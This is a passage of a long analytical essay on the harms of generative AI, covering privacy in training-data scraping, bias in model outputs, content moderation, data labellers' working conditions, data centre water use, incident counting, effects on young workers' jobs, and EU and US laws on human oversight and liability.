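If better filtering can satisfy one regulator, at least part of the intrusion came from how OpenAI scraped rather than from scraping itself. But masking has limits, because a post about a rare illness in a small town may identify its author even without a name.

Amnesty supports its view of proportionality by comparing scraping to facial recognition, which also relies on large numbers of pictures taken without consent. The comparison is only partly convincing, because a facial recognition database exists to identify people, while a language model can learn grammar from a blog post without anyone knowing who wrote it.

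The briefing also barely weighs what people would lose under a ban, although proportionality requires comparing harms and benefits. The full Canadian report, the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Joint Investigation of OpenAI OpCo, LLC* (2026), notes that limits on ChatGPT may also limit its users' freedom of expression. OpenAI cited benefits for education, research and creativity.

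#### What the ban would cover

The briefing defines unlawful scraping as bulk collection "without protection against non-consensual collection of personal data". A company with a good enough filter could therefore avoid the ban. Amnesty International's press release defines unlawful scraping as any bulk collection of training data through the web, which would cover almost every large model. The briefing's narrower definition is much easier to defend. The briefing also proposes banning systems that have shown patterns of discrimination, however the developer obtained the data.

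Amnesty presents small, specialised models as an alternative, saying that they often use local or industry data and need fewer resources. But developers can train small models on scraped text too, so size is a poor guide to whether a model's training respected people's privacy. The briefing's definition of "standalone" products leaves out software in which generative AI is an added feature, such as a word processor with a writing assistant. A government that applied this definition literally would ban a chatbot but allow the same model, trained on the same scraped data, inside a word processor.

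OpenAI replied that it excludes sources that aggregate large amounts of personal data and trains its models not to answer requests for private information. Amnesty had not verified this and said it did not directly affect the findings. OpenAI's claim should matter, because one of the briefing's questions is whether developers keep personal data out of training. Meta cited its commitment to the UN principles and sent a list of links, saying it lacked time for a detailed reply. Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stability AI had not replied when the briefing came out.

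### What courts and regulators have decided

Italy's data protection authority imposed the best-known European penalty, fining OpenAI €15 million for training ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis, and for a lack of transparency (Bloomberg Government, *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body*, 2024). The Court of Rome annulled the decision on 18 March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Italian court cancelled EUR 15 million Italian Data Protection Authority fine*). PPC Land reports that the court ruled only on jurisdiction and did not examine whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR, so the annulment is not evidence that the training was lawful.

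A Munich court did rule on the substance of a different complaint, finding that OpenAI's models had breached copyright by memorising musical works and reproducing them in response to simple prompts. The ruling helps composers and publishers, but copyright is little use to people who object to a stranger's post about them being in the training data.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has shown that regulators can act before a model is trained. Several large technology companies had planned to train models on private messages that their AI agents could read. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalized intelligence tools* (2026), published on 4 December, says that such training does not comply with the GDPR and that the companies have promised not to do it. People who wrote to a user of such an agent would probably never have known that their messages were used. Nobody can reliably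 remove data from a model after training, so a promise not to train on it, if the companies keep it, protects these people better than a fine years later.

Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, warned in September that proposed changes to EU law would make everything people have entered into digital systems "fair game" for AI companies, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes* (2026).

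Most people whose posts helped to train a model have probably lost very little in practice. By the UN's measure of severity, the harm is slight for each person, but it affects an enormous number of people and is hard to reverse. This justifies strict rules on what developers may collect. The case for withdrawing products that people already use is weaker, because withdrawal would not restore anyone's privacy unless the developer also destroyed the data and the model.

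### How skewed data becomes skewed output

A model learns which words and images tend to occur together, whether or not the pattern is fair or accurate. It can copy a bias in its training data or exaggerate it. Suppose 70% of the captioned pictures of surgeons in the data show men. A model that matched that proportion would draw a man seven times out of ten, but one that always chose the most likely picture would draw a man every time.

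An Australian study that Amnesty cites used DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, to make pictures of the country's pharmacists. Women make up 64% of the profession but only 29.7% of the pharmacists in the pictures, and none of the pharmacists pictured had dark skin. No single picture is an error, so this bias, like bias in hiring, can be seen only by counting across many cases.

Newer models are not always less biased. In October 2025 MIT Technology Review tested GPT-5 on 105 sentences about caste in India. The model had to complete each one with "Dalit", a member of the group at the bottom of the caste system, or "Brahmin", a member of the highest caste. It chose the stereotypical answer for 80 of them (76%). The older GPT-4o had refused to complete 42% of the sentences, whereas GPT-5 almost never refused. The test shows that OpenAI's post-training had not removed the association, but the 76%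 does not measure how often caste bias appears in ordinary answers, because researchers designed the sentences to provoke stereotypes. The association could still harm job applicants if an employer used the model to describe them. Wilson, Sim and colleagues found that recruiters may also adopt a model's bias.

Amnesty goes further and says models become more racist as they and their datasets grow. It relies on a 2023 study by Birhane and colleagues, who found more hateful content in larger collections of images and captions, and more racist classifications in the models trained on them. These findings are a strong reason to filter large datasets, but they can't show that today's chatbots generally become more racist as they grow, because developers now choose their data differently and change a model's behaviour a great deal after pretraining.

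Bias can also affect voting advice. The Dutch data protection authority found that chatbots mentioned centrist parties too rarely and steered users towards the far right or the green-left alliance.

Efforts to protect privacy may make bias worse. The EDPB suggests that developers consider replacing real personal data with synthetic data, which a model generates. But Amnesty warns that synthetic data can reproduce the biases of the model that made it and pass them on to the next model. Developers who use it would need to check whether small groups are still represented accurately. That requires some reliable information about those groups, which may itself be sensitive.

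### Moderation in languages with little training data

Social networks increasingly use language models to decide whether a post breaks their rules. Older software mostly looked for forbidden words. A language model can take the rest of the sentence into account, so it may recognise that someone is quoting a slur to condemn it. It does this less reliably in languages that made up little of its training data, where it may miss slang, irony or local political references.

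Small differences in accuracy matter at this scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people write a million posts each in English and in Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and Ethiopia, and that 1% of the posts break the rules. A model that wrongly flags 1% of acceptable English posts would remove 9,900. If it wrongly flags 5% in Tigrinya, it would remove 49,500. Even if the model caught every rule-breaking post, about five out of six posts it removed in Tigrinya would be acceptable.

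People who read the language could correct these mistakes on appeal, but some companies have been cutting staff who do or support this work. Meta said in 2024 that it had begun training language models on its content rules, and X announced a shift towards machine learning. Both had laid off thousands of moderators. TikTok told a British parliamentary committee in November 2025 that more sophisticated AI had reduced the number of trust and safety staff it needed, including some who trained moderators.

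There is little evidence that language models in particular remove too much content. Amnesty gives no rate of wrongful removals, and a report it cites for the claim dates from 2019, before companies used these models for moderation. Amnesty's most striking example is from October 2023, when Instagram's translation software inserted the word "terrorist" into the profiles of some Palestinian users. Meta apologised for the error, which was a mistranslation rather than a removal, although a moderator who relied on it could easily have made a wrong decision.

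One way Meta uses a model may protect lawful speech. The model takes posts out of the review queue when it is confident that they break no rule, which leaves reviewers more time for doubtful cases. Whether this helps speakers of smaller languages depends on how often the model is confident about their posts. Meta could settle much of the argument by publishing error rates for each language.

A developer can also restrict speech on purpose. DeepSeek R1, a Chinese chatbot model, refused to answer questions about the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A person checking its output for errors would find none, because there is no answer to check.

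### The people who label the data

Filters learn to detect descriptions of child abuse from examples that people have read and labelled. TIME magazine reported in January 2023 that OpenAI had hired the outsourcing company Sama for this work. Sama's employees in Kenya took home between about $1.32 and $2 an hour for labelling text about sexual abuse, murder, torture and suicide. Three of them said they had to read 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, or one every two to four minutes, while Sama said the number was 70.

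The workers TIME interviewed said the job had scarred them mentally. One had recurring visions after reading a description of abuse. Sama said it offered individual and group counselling, but workers said the sessions were unhelpful and hard to attend because of the pressure to work quickly. Sama ended the contract early.

OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for the work, at least six times what the workers received. Sama replied that this rate also covered other costs and that its pay was fair for the region. The wages may be ordinary in Nairobi, so the stronger complaint concerns the workload and the lack of adequate care. Improving conditions would have cost little. Doubling a $2 wage would have added $2 an hour to the bill, and halving the number of passages each worker had to label would at most have doubled the cost per passage.

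Better evidence on psychological harm comes from people who moderated Facebook posts in Kenya, also for Sama. In December 2024 The Guardian reported that a doctor had diagnosed more than 140 of them with post-traumatic stress disorder. These moderators were suing Meta and Sama, and may have been more badly affected than colleagues who weren't. They also saw pictures and videos, which may be worse than text. We therefore can't use the diagnoses to estimate how common the disorder is among people who label text for chatbots, but they show that this kind of work can cause lasting illness.

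Workers have continued to report harm since the first version of ChatGPT. The labour-rights organisation Equidem interviewed more than 100 data labellers and content moderators in several countries for a 2025 report, and many described anxiety, depression and other psychological harm. Interviews like these are good evidence that such harm can occur, but not of how common it is.

These workers are part of the human oversight that companies cite when they describe their products as safe. Their work protects users, some of them children, from material that the workers had to read. Having people review more flagged conversations or pictures, as some have proposed, would protect more users but expose more reviewers. That risk is a reason to limit the hours anyone spends on this work, pay for proper treatment, and let software handle obvious cases. It doesn't justify giving up human review, because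 users would often see the material instead.

Under the Guiding Principles, a developer that sets the task and the price contributes to the harm if the contractor can't do the work safely at that price. Hiring the workers through another company doesn't remove that responsibility.

### Water and power for data centres

Data centres turn almost all of their electricity into heat. Many remove the heat by evaporating water, so in dry regions they can compete with local people for water.

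In Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, Chile, residents fought a Google data centre planned during a long drought. The project could have drawn up to 169 litres of water a second. At that rate it would have used nearly 15 million litres a day, enough for almost 100,000 people using 150 litres each. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the permit because the authorities had not properly considered how climate change would affect the water supply. Google said that September it would restart the process with an air-cooled design.

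The Cerrillos dispute began before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Google also needs data centres for search, email and video. Amnesty describes the residents' struggle as a harm of generative AI, but the case is better evidence of what an ordinary environmental law can achieve. The court ruled before construction began, and Google changed the feature that residents objected to most.

Amazon gave a similar answer about Querétaro, a dry region of Mexico where communities oppose its data centres. It told Amnesty that its data centres there are designed to be cooled by air and "will not require the ongoing use of cooling water in operations". If so, this answers much of the complaint about water. But air cooling usually takes more electricity, and according to the briefing, Amazon said little about its energy use. The company also gave its water use in several countries as percentages, from which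 residents can't work out how many litres a particular site uses.

Total demand is growing. Google's 2024 environmental report showed that the company's greenhouse gas emissions had risen 48% since 2019, mainly because of data centres and suppliers. Microsoft's had risen 29% since 2020. Both figures cover everything the companies run, so they don't measure the emissions from generative AI alone.

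Microsoft told Amnesty that it is investing in carbon-free energy and intends to keep the electricity costs of its data centres off household bills. Like Amazon, it also aims to be "water positive" by 2030, which means returning more water than it consumes. Because the target is worldwide, a company can meet it by restoring a river somewhere else, which may not help a dry town near a data centre.

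Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering has called for mandatory reporting of the energy and water that AI uses. It would cost companies little to publish these figures for each data centre, before construction and every year afterwards, and people living nearby could then compare the figures with what the local river and power grid can supply.

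## How much harm there is and how much of it AI causes

The harm from a false court citation, a bombed school and a data centre's water permit can't be measured in a common unit, and nobody keeps a complete record of any of these kinds of harm. Estimates of how much harm AI does therefore depend on which cases someone recorded, and the best-known databases rely mostly on news reports.

### What incident databases count

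The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms from AI systems. Anyone can submit a news story or other document, and editors give each event one number, however many reports describe it. By mid-November 2026, the numbers had reached 1,828. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which showed about 18,935 incidents and hazards on 10 November, up from about 17,629 in mid-September.

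The OECD's total is ten times as large partly because software gathers the news and an AI model labels it. The total also includes hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm but haven't. Six of the 16 newest entries on 10 November were hazards, including Microsoft's lobbying against a ban on Chinese parts for data centres and Norway's decision to restrict data centres before they caused a power shortage. The labels can be wrong. According to the AI-written summary of a police warning in Hyderabad, hackers with AI agents had caused significant fraud, yet the model classed the story as a hazard on the grounds that no harm had occurred.

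Neither total reflects how serious each event was. In the AI Incident Database, the strike on the school in Minab counts as one incident, as does a graduation ceremony in Arizona at which a name-reading system skipped some of the students. A Taiwanese romance scam with more than 20,000 alleged victims counts the same as a Japanese bus that hit a stone wall and injured nobody. These databases also cover every kind of AI. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) sorted the 148 entries added to the database from May to July 2026, of which 18 concerned robots, self-driving cars and other systems in the physical world.

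Much harm never enters a database because no journalist reports it, or because the report appears where the editors don't look. Atherton, who works on the database, noticed AI-made videos around Kosovo's election and searched local coverage for older cases. As a result, at least 15 of the 148 entries come from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurs. An equally careful search of newspapers in many other countries would presumably turn up a similar number.

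Common mistakes are also easy to miss, because they stop being news. Atherton classed 19 of the entries as failures in legal filings, policy papers, journalism and other formal records, but Charlotin's specialised database lists 435 court cases with AI fabrications from April to June alone.

Booth (2026) reported for TIME that the count of incidents grew by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024, and that 2025 had passed the 2024 total by October. Cybernews counted 346 incidents for the whole of 2025, according to TechRound. The rise could come from more harm, but also from more users, more interest from journalists or more time for editors to add old cases. One entry from the 2026 batch, for example, concerns a wrongful arrest in 2021. *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (Our World in Data, 2025) notes that past years' totals keep changing as old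 cases are added.

The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This is weak evidence that harm is falling, because the share would also fall if newspapers printed more stories about other AI topics, such as AI companies' stock prices.

### Complaints, lawsuits, surveys and official statistics

Figures based on complaints, such as the FBI's on AI fraud, include only cases where people know that something has happened to them, suspect AI and find somewhere to report it. Where companies do the reporting, a single company can change the total, as Amazon did with its reports of child abuse material.

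Lawsuits contain more detail, and a court may eventually test the evidence. But people rarely sue unless the loss is large and they can identify a defendant who can pay. One event can also produce many suits, such as the 41 that OpenAI faces over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge.

Surveys can reach people who never complained to anyone, but respondents can report only what they noticed or believe. The French Treasury cites a 2025 survey in which 62% of French people thought AI put jobs at risk. That figure measures worry and would be a poor estimate of how many jobs have been lost.

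Payroll records and death registers include people who don't know that AI affected them, which makes these records the best place to look for a harm spread thinly over a large population. But a payroll record doesn't show why a company hired nobody, so researchers have to infer the cause.

### From a count to a rate

Editors added 101 entries to the AI Incident Database from August to October 2025 (Atherton, 2025) and 148 from May to July 2026, a rise of 47%.

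Use grew as well. Bengio and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that at least 700 million people used leading AI systems every week, and by late 2026 more than a billion people used AI. Taking 700 million for the earlier period and a billion for the later one gives

101 ÷ 700 million = 0.144 entries per million users

148 ÷ 1,000 million = 0.148 entries per million users

The rate now rises by 3%, which is almost nothing, but small changes to the inputs alter the result. ChatGPT alone had 800 million weekly users in October 2025, and the rate rises by 17% if that replaces 700 million as the starting figure. The rate falls by 8% if we keep 700 million but leave out the 15 entries from Kosovo. The user figures are rough and the number of entries depends on how much time the editors have, so none of these results is a good measure of danger. They do show that a 47% rise in incidents is not evidence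 that the average user faces more risk.

The count still matters because police forces and crisis lines have to help every victim. If the rate stays the same while the number of users grows by 43%, the number of victims also grows by 43%.

A rate per user also doesn't measure the risk to people who never used the product. Deepfakes made up 179 of the 346 incidents in 2025. A woman shown in a fake nude may never have used an image generator, and her risk depends on how many people around her have one.

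### How to tell what AI caused

Even a complete list of incidents would not show how much harm AI had caused, because some of the listed harm would have happened without it. The OECD's monitor includes Qantas' plan to cut 850 office jobs in Australia, which combines AI with outsourcing to Accenture in India. If Qantas would have moved 600 of those jobs without AI (a hypothetical figure), then AI caused the loss of 250 jobs, although all 850 appear under an AI incident.

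Harm often has several causes, and their shares need not add up to 100%. Suppose 100 people lose money to a cloned voice, and either removing the AI or having the bank hold the transfers for a day would have prevented every loss. Then AI caused all 100 losses, and so did the bank's lax procedure. At Minab, too, a false record and the lack of anyone to correct it may both have been necessary for the harm. People who argue over whether "the AI" or "the humans" caused a disaster often assume that it must be one or the other.

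A documented case can show that an AI tool caused harm, while an average effect shows the net change in harm. Suppose clinicians make 50 serious errors in 10,000 visits. They then adopt an AI tool that prevents 20 of these errors but leads them into ten new ones, so the total falls to 40. If a journalist accurately documented all ten new errors, readers might conclude that the tool was dangerous. A researcher who compared only the totals would find ten fewer errors and could conclude that it was safe. The researcher would not see that ten patients had been worse off, because the 20 prevented errors more than offset the new ones in the total.

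Randomised trials are the most reliable way to estimate an average effect, since chance decides who gets the tool. Nobody can randomly assign generative AI to a country's labour market, so economists compare jobs that AI could affect a lot with jobs it could affect only a little. They disagree about what else differs between the two groups.

### Young people's jobs in the United States

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American employers. The paper's main sample follows firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month. The paper divides occupations into five groups by how much of the work language models could do or speed up.

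From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the others (89% of its starting level instead of 110%).

About half of this 19% gap, the study's best-known figure, comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. Most of the change came from employers hiring fewer young people, not from more people leaving or being dismissed, so the figure does not mean that a fifth of young workers lost their jobs. More experienced workers had no comparable gap, and the researchers found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy.

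Critics of the study's first version (August 2025) proposed other causes. Google economists blamed interest rates, according to Fortune (2026), but the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026, long after rates had peaked. *Is it AI or is it remote work that's spiking youth unemployment?* (Dobson, 2026) describes research suggesting that working from home gives employers less reason to hire young people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still found a gap after allowing for remote work. They also found that the decline was concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks, while employment was flat or rising where people use it more as an aid. Neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously produce that pattern.

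There are also good reasons for doubt. Employment in the more and less exposed occupations had already diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and ADP's sample contains few very small firms. The gap also shrinks when the researchers account for education. This could mean that demand for graduates fell for a reason unrelated to AI, or that AI is good at what people learn at university, in which case adjusting for education removes part of AI's real effect. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026) describes its results as "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates".

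### France, Canada and the Nordic countries

The French evidence looks similar at first. *Generative AI*, a study by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues that the Banque de France published in October 2026, compared hiring across more than 1,500 occupations. After November 2022, permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28.3% in the occupations most exposed to AI and 7.5% in the least exposed, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). The difference between these occupations was much smaller for older workers.

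But young people in exposed jobs were also leaving them less often. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that endings of permanent contracts fell by 23% in the most exposed occupations and 6% in the least exposed. With these changes, a firm that used to hire 200 young people a year and lose 200 would hire 144 and lose 154. Its young workforce would shrink by ten, even though it hired 56 fewer people. Bergeaud and colleagues found no significant difference in total employment between firms that used AI intensively and other firms. People who already have a job may hardly notice such a change, but those looking for their first one find fewer openings.

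The fall in exposed occupations amounts to about 75,000 permanent hires a year. Rahmoune (2026) reported this figure in *Alerte sur l'emploi des jeunes* under a headline saying that AI had destroyed 75,000 permanent jobs a year. A drop in hiring is not the same as a loss of jobs, particularly when fewer people are leaving, and the study doesn't establish that AI was the cause. If the 75,000 is the total fall, hiring in these occupations would still have fallen by about 20,000 a year had it declined only as much as in the least exposed ones.

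Statistics Canada researchers, however, found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline in youth hiring (MoneySense, *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*, November 2026). Young people were also finding fewer openings in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests a cause that affects the whole economy. In an earlier Statistics Canada paper, *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence*, Mehdi and Frenette (2026) could not separate the effects of AI from those of the pandemic's aftermath, rapid population change and the trade dispute with the United States.

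Almost 90% of Canadian firms that adopted AI reported no change in employment, according to Signal49's *AI on the Horizon*. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a firm that replaced two junior posts with two senior ones would also report no change. The Bank of Canada found that unemployed people have had more trouble finding work in highly exposed occupations, which resembles the American pattern. But its comparison starts in 2019, so it includes the pandemic and three years before ChatGPT.

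If generative AI is harming young workers' job prospects, the effect should appear early in Norway, where 35% of workers used it in their jobs in 2025, the highest share in Europe, against an EU average of 15%. Researchers there used three methods and found no evidence that AI makes young workers particularly vulnerable, Norwegian SciTech News (2026) reports. In Sweden, by contrast, Örebro University's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people* (2026) describes worsening job prospects for young people in AI-related fields while employment of older workers rises. The Swedish researchers attribute the overall fall in job advertisements mainly to a weak economy.

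AI has probably reduced the hiring of young people in some American occupations. The evidence for this is that the decline is concentrated where AI automates work and has lasted so long. Nobody can yet reliably estimate how much of the decline AI caused. The results from Norway and Canada suggest that the effect is not large everywhere, though firms' use of AI is still growing.

Incident databases could hardly have detected any of this, because an applicant who never gets an interview doesn't know whether AI was involved, and journalists have no event to report. Atherton put only five of the 148 entries from May to July under economic, employment, pricing and profiling harms.

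### The case that the harm is small

A sceptic could argue that incidents are rare relative to the number of users. If there were roughly 346 incidents in a year and at least 700 million people use AI every week, there was about one incident for every two million users. Few products with that many users could avoid some terrible cases. People who hear about those cases but not about the uneventful conversations will overestimate the danger.

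The sceptic would add that most of these harms are old. Fraudsters impersonated relatives, pupils humiliated classmates and lawyers misquoted judgments long before chatbots existed, so a database entry that begins with "AI-generated" may describe a crime that people already committed by other means. More than 95% of the losses in the FBI's figures for 2025 had no reported link to AI.

The argument is strongest on benefits, which incident counts leave out. Bengio and colleagues, whose subject is risk, note that people already use these systems to good effect in healthcare, research and education. Nobody files an incident report when AI Consult, the tool tested in Nairobi, stops a clinician from making a mistake. The OECD's software has a category for "beneficial use", but the published total covers only incidents and hazards. Counting harms without subtracting benefits makes any useful technology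 look bad. A rule that prevented 10 harmful errors by removing a tool that prevents 20 would leave more patients injured, even if only the 10 patients harmed by the tool could be identified.

The figure of one in two million is the weakest part, since it comes from dividing an incomplete list of news events by a fairly good count of users. If one of the 346 entries involved 20,000 victims, as the Taiwanese scam allegedly did, counting people instead of events would raise the rate almost sixtyfold. Old crimes do now have new tools, but that doesn't show that AI adds little. Sexual deepfakes existed before Grok, for example, but Grok probably led many more people to make them.

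Even after these corrections, anyone who wants to ban or restrict a use of AI should still have to estimate the benefits people would lose.

### Why rights are not settled by averages

Human-rights advocates object mainly to what the sceptics' arithmetic is used to decide. In *Who Is AI Risk For?*, Domino and Weedon (2026) argue that risk depends partly on what people choose to name, measure and address, and is not simply an objective property of a model. They mainly criticise AI companies for focusing on future catastrophes and technical safeguards, which they think pushes aside questions of rights, accountability and remedy. The criticism also applies to totals of harm and benefit, because whoever adds them up has to decide how many hours of saved office work offset the harm a fake nude does to a girl, and the girl has no say in that decision.

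The people who benefit from AI are often not the people it injures. Grok's users, for example, enjoyed pictures that harmed strangers. Rights belong to individuals, and a tenant who loses her flat because of a model's false summary gets no share of what other tenants gain from the model.

The reply has limits, because patients who would be misdiagnosed without AI have rights too. A government that banned a tool like AI Consult to protect the few people it misleads would fail a larger number of people who can't be identified. The test of proportionality also depends on how many people a measure helps and hurts, so advocates need averages as much as their opponents do.

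Vaccination policy considers both total harm and harm to individuals. Health authorities recommend a vaccine because it prevents far more illness than it causes, but many countries also compensate the few people it seriously injures. Similarly, a hospital could be right to use an AI tool that reduces errors overall and still owe an explanation and compensation to a patient the tool harmed.

A low rate of harm is also a poor reason to leave out a cheap precaution. Suppose a check costs one cent per user and would prevent one death for every two million users. It would cost $20,000 per life saved, far less than governments routinely spend to prevent a death on the roads. Even if the product were very safe on average, the family of someone who died could still say that the company should have included the check.

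## Which laws apply and whether they reduce harm

A company may have a legal duty to take a cheap precaution even where no law mentions AI. Courts have begun to apply older laws to generative AI, but victims often find these laws hard to use. Most of the rules legislators have written for AI either don't apply yet or concern a different kind of harm.

### How older laws apply to AI

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries in its search results. The court rejected the defence that users can check the answers themselves and know not to trust AI blindly, the security researcher Schneier writes in *AI and Liability* (2026). If other courts follow, small print telling users to check a chatbot's answers will do less to protect the company behind it.

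Older laws can also apply to the supplier of a tool as well as the organisation that uses it. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal judge in California ruled in 2024 that a rejected job applicant could sue Workday as an agent of the employers that used its screening software. The judge let the case continue without deciding whether the software discriminated. The same reasoning could apply to a developer whose language model ranks CVs, although the case isn't about chatbots.

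A person suing for negligence must show that a company was careless and that its carelessness caused the harm, which is difficult without access to the model or its records. Product liability is often easier for victims because they have to prove a defect rather than carelessness. The EU's Product Liability Directive, which covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026, counts software as a product. It also lets courts presume a defect or a causal link when the technology makes proof excessively difficult. It covers death, injury and damaged property, but not discrimination or a lost job. A proposed AI Liability Directive would have helped with some other claims, but the European Commission withdrew it in February 2025. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) notes that the proposal has no successor.

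### What the EU requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act sorts systems by risk. It bans nine practices, including "nudification" apps, and places extra duties on high-risk uses. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists sorting CVs, scoring exams and deciding who gets credit as high-risk.

Article 14 requires that people can "effectively" oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. The provider, usually the developer, must supply the system in a form that lets its overseers do the following, according to the text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page:

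- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires the deployer to assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* says Article 14 requires that a human be able to override the system but doesn't require one to be present. Neither article requires a person to approve every decision.

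These duties don't apply yet. The EU had planned to enforce them from August 2026 for most high-risk uses, but postponed them this year. Under the new timetable in European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October, they apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The EU postponed them partly because the European standards bodies missed two deadlines for the technical standards that would tell companies how to comply. Those bodies published the first standard, on quality management, in October 2026. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* argues that until the duties apply, only contracts between suppliers and customers can settle whether a human check is real.

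Other parts of the Act are already in force. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) gives 2 August as the date when the rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, became enforceable. These rules cover areas such as documentation, copyright and, for the most powerful models, large-scale risks, but they don't require anyone to check a model's individual answers.

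Even in 2028, Article 14 won't cover many of the cases in which generative AI has done harm. The Act exempts military systems. It treats some AI that judges use to research and interpret the law as high-risk, but not the chatbots lawyers use. People who use AI for personal purposes don't count as deployers under the Act, so nobody has a duty to oversee the conversation when someone asks ChatGPT about their own symptoms.

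A company that puts a general system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties, as Mills (2026) explains in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. An employer who uses a general chatbot to rank applicants would therefore have to answer for a model whose training it can't inspect. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the duties into questions for such an employer, including who is responsible for oversight and whether the overseers know enough about AI to do it.

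The housing office that used a language model to summarise applications for rent aid would be a borderline case. Judging who is eligible for public benefits is a high-risk use, but the Act exempts some systems that only prepare material and don't materially influence the decision. The city could argue that summarising is preparation, and the tenant could reply that the summary effectively determined the decision because the caseworker read nothing else. The tenant's argument is stronger, but she would first have to find out that the caseworker had read only the summary.

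### When the reviewer can't catch the error

Article 14 requires "effective" oversight, which means more than having a person present. But Baum and Laux point out that it is hard to set a threshold for effectiveness when nobody agrees on what counts as safe enough. A reviewer who catches 95% of errors could have the same training, stop button and written guidance on automation bias as one who catches 5%.

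In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the Act's clause on automation bias, which they believe is the first in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The clause puts the duty on the provider, although the deployer controls important causes of the bias, such as workload. They see a considerable risk that providers will treat the clause as a duty to post a warning. The trial with trained physicians in Pakistan suggested that warnings do little. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a trial in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI.

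A breach would also be hard to prove. One wrong approval doesn't show that a reviewer deferred to the machine, and many decisions have no agreed right answer. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine the conditions of the work, including when reviewers approved each decision. An expert could then see, for example, if a caseworker had approved ninety refusals in a day. Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the clause should require measures that reduce the bias, and that technical standards should refer to current research on it.

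Involving a human in an automated decision can weaken the legal protection of the person it affects. The GDPR gives people special rights over decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so a company may avoid the matching duties by having somebody click "approve". Wilson and colleagues add that the withdrawn AI Liability Directive excluded systems in which a human played a role, which gave companies a reason to claim human involvement. In 2023 the EU's highest court narrowed the GDPR loophole by ruling that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

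Wilson and colleagues also quote the researcher Ben Green, who argues that oversight policies let agencies "shirk accountability for any harms that result". The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls the human in such a system a "moral crumple zone", because the human takes the blame much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Some reviewers do deserve blame. The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* could have looked up the cases they cited, and the judge was right to fine them. But the caseworker had five minutes and no file, so disciplining the caseworker would punish the wrong person and do nothing to protect the next tenant.

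A law could address much of this by requiring deployers to measure how many errors their reviewers catch. An office could plant known errors among real summaries and remove them before they affected anyone. If reviewers caught 12 of 60, the office would know that its check missed about 80% of errors and would have to allow more time or change the screen. Measurement could also show that review makes decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues cite an analysis by Vaccaro and others of more than 100 studies, in which people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the person or the AI working alone.

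### American states and the federal government

The United States has no comprehensive federal privacy law, as Darapaneni and colleagues note, and no general federal AI law, so states have written most of the rules.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful models. The largest must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and developers must report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. The law also protects employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It imposes similar publication duties, a 72-hour limit for reporting incidents and fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect the same day and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Those audits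 start in 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The Tumbler Ridge shooter killed eight people. A developer could therefore comply fully with the law's framework for catastrophes and still have no plan for users like her or Adam Raine. The law may be worthwhile for the dangers it addresses, but it does not prove that states have dealt with present harms.

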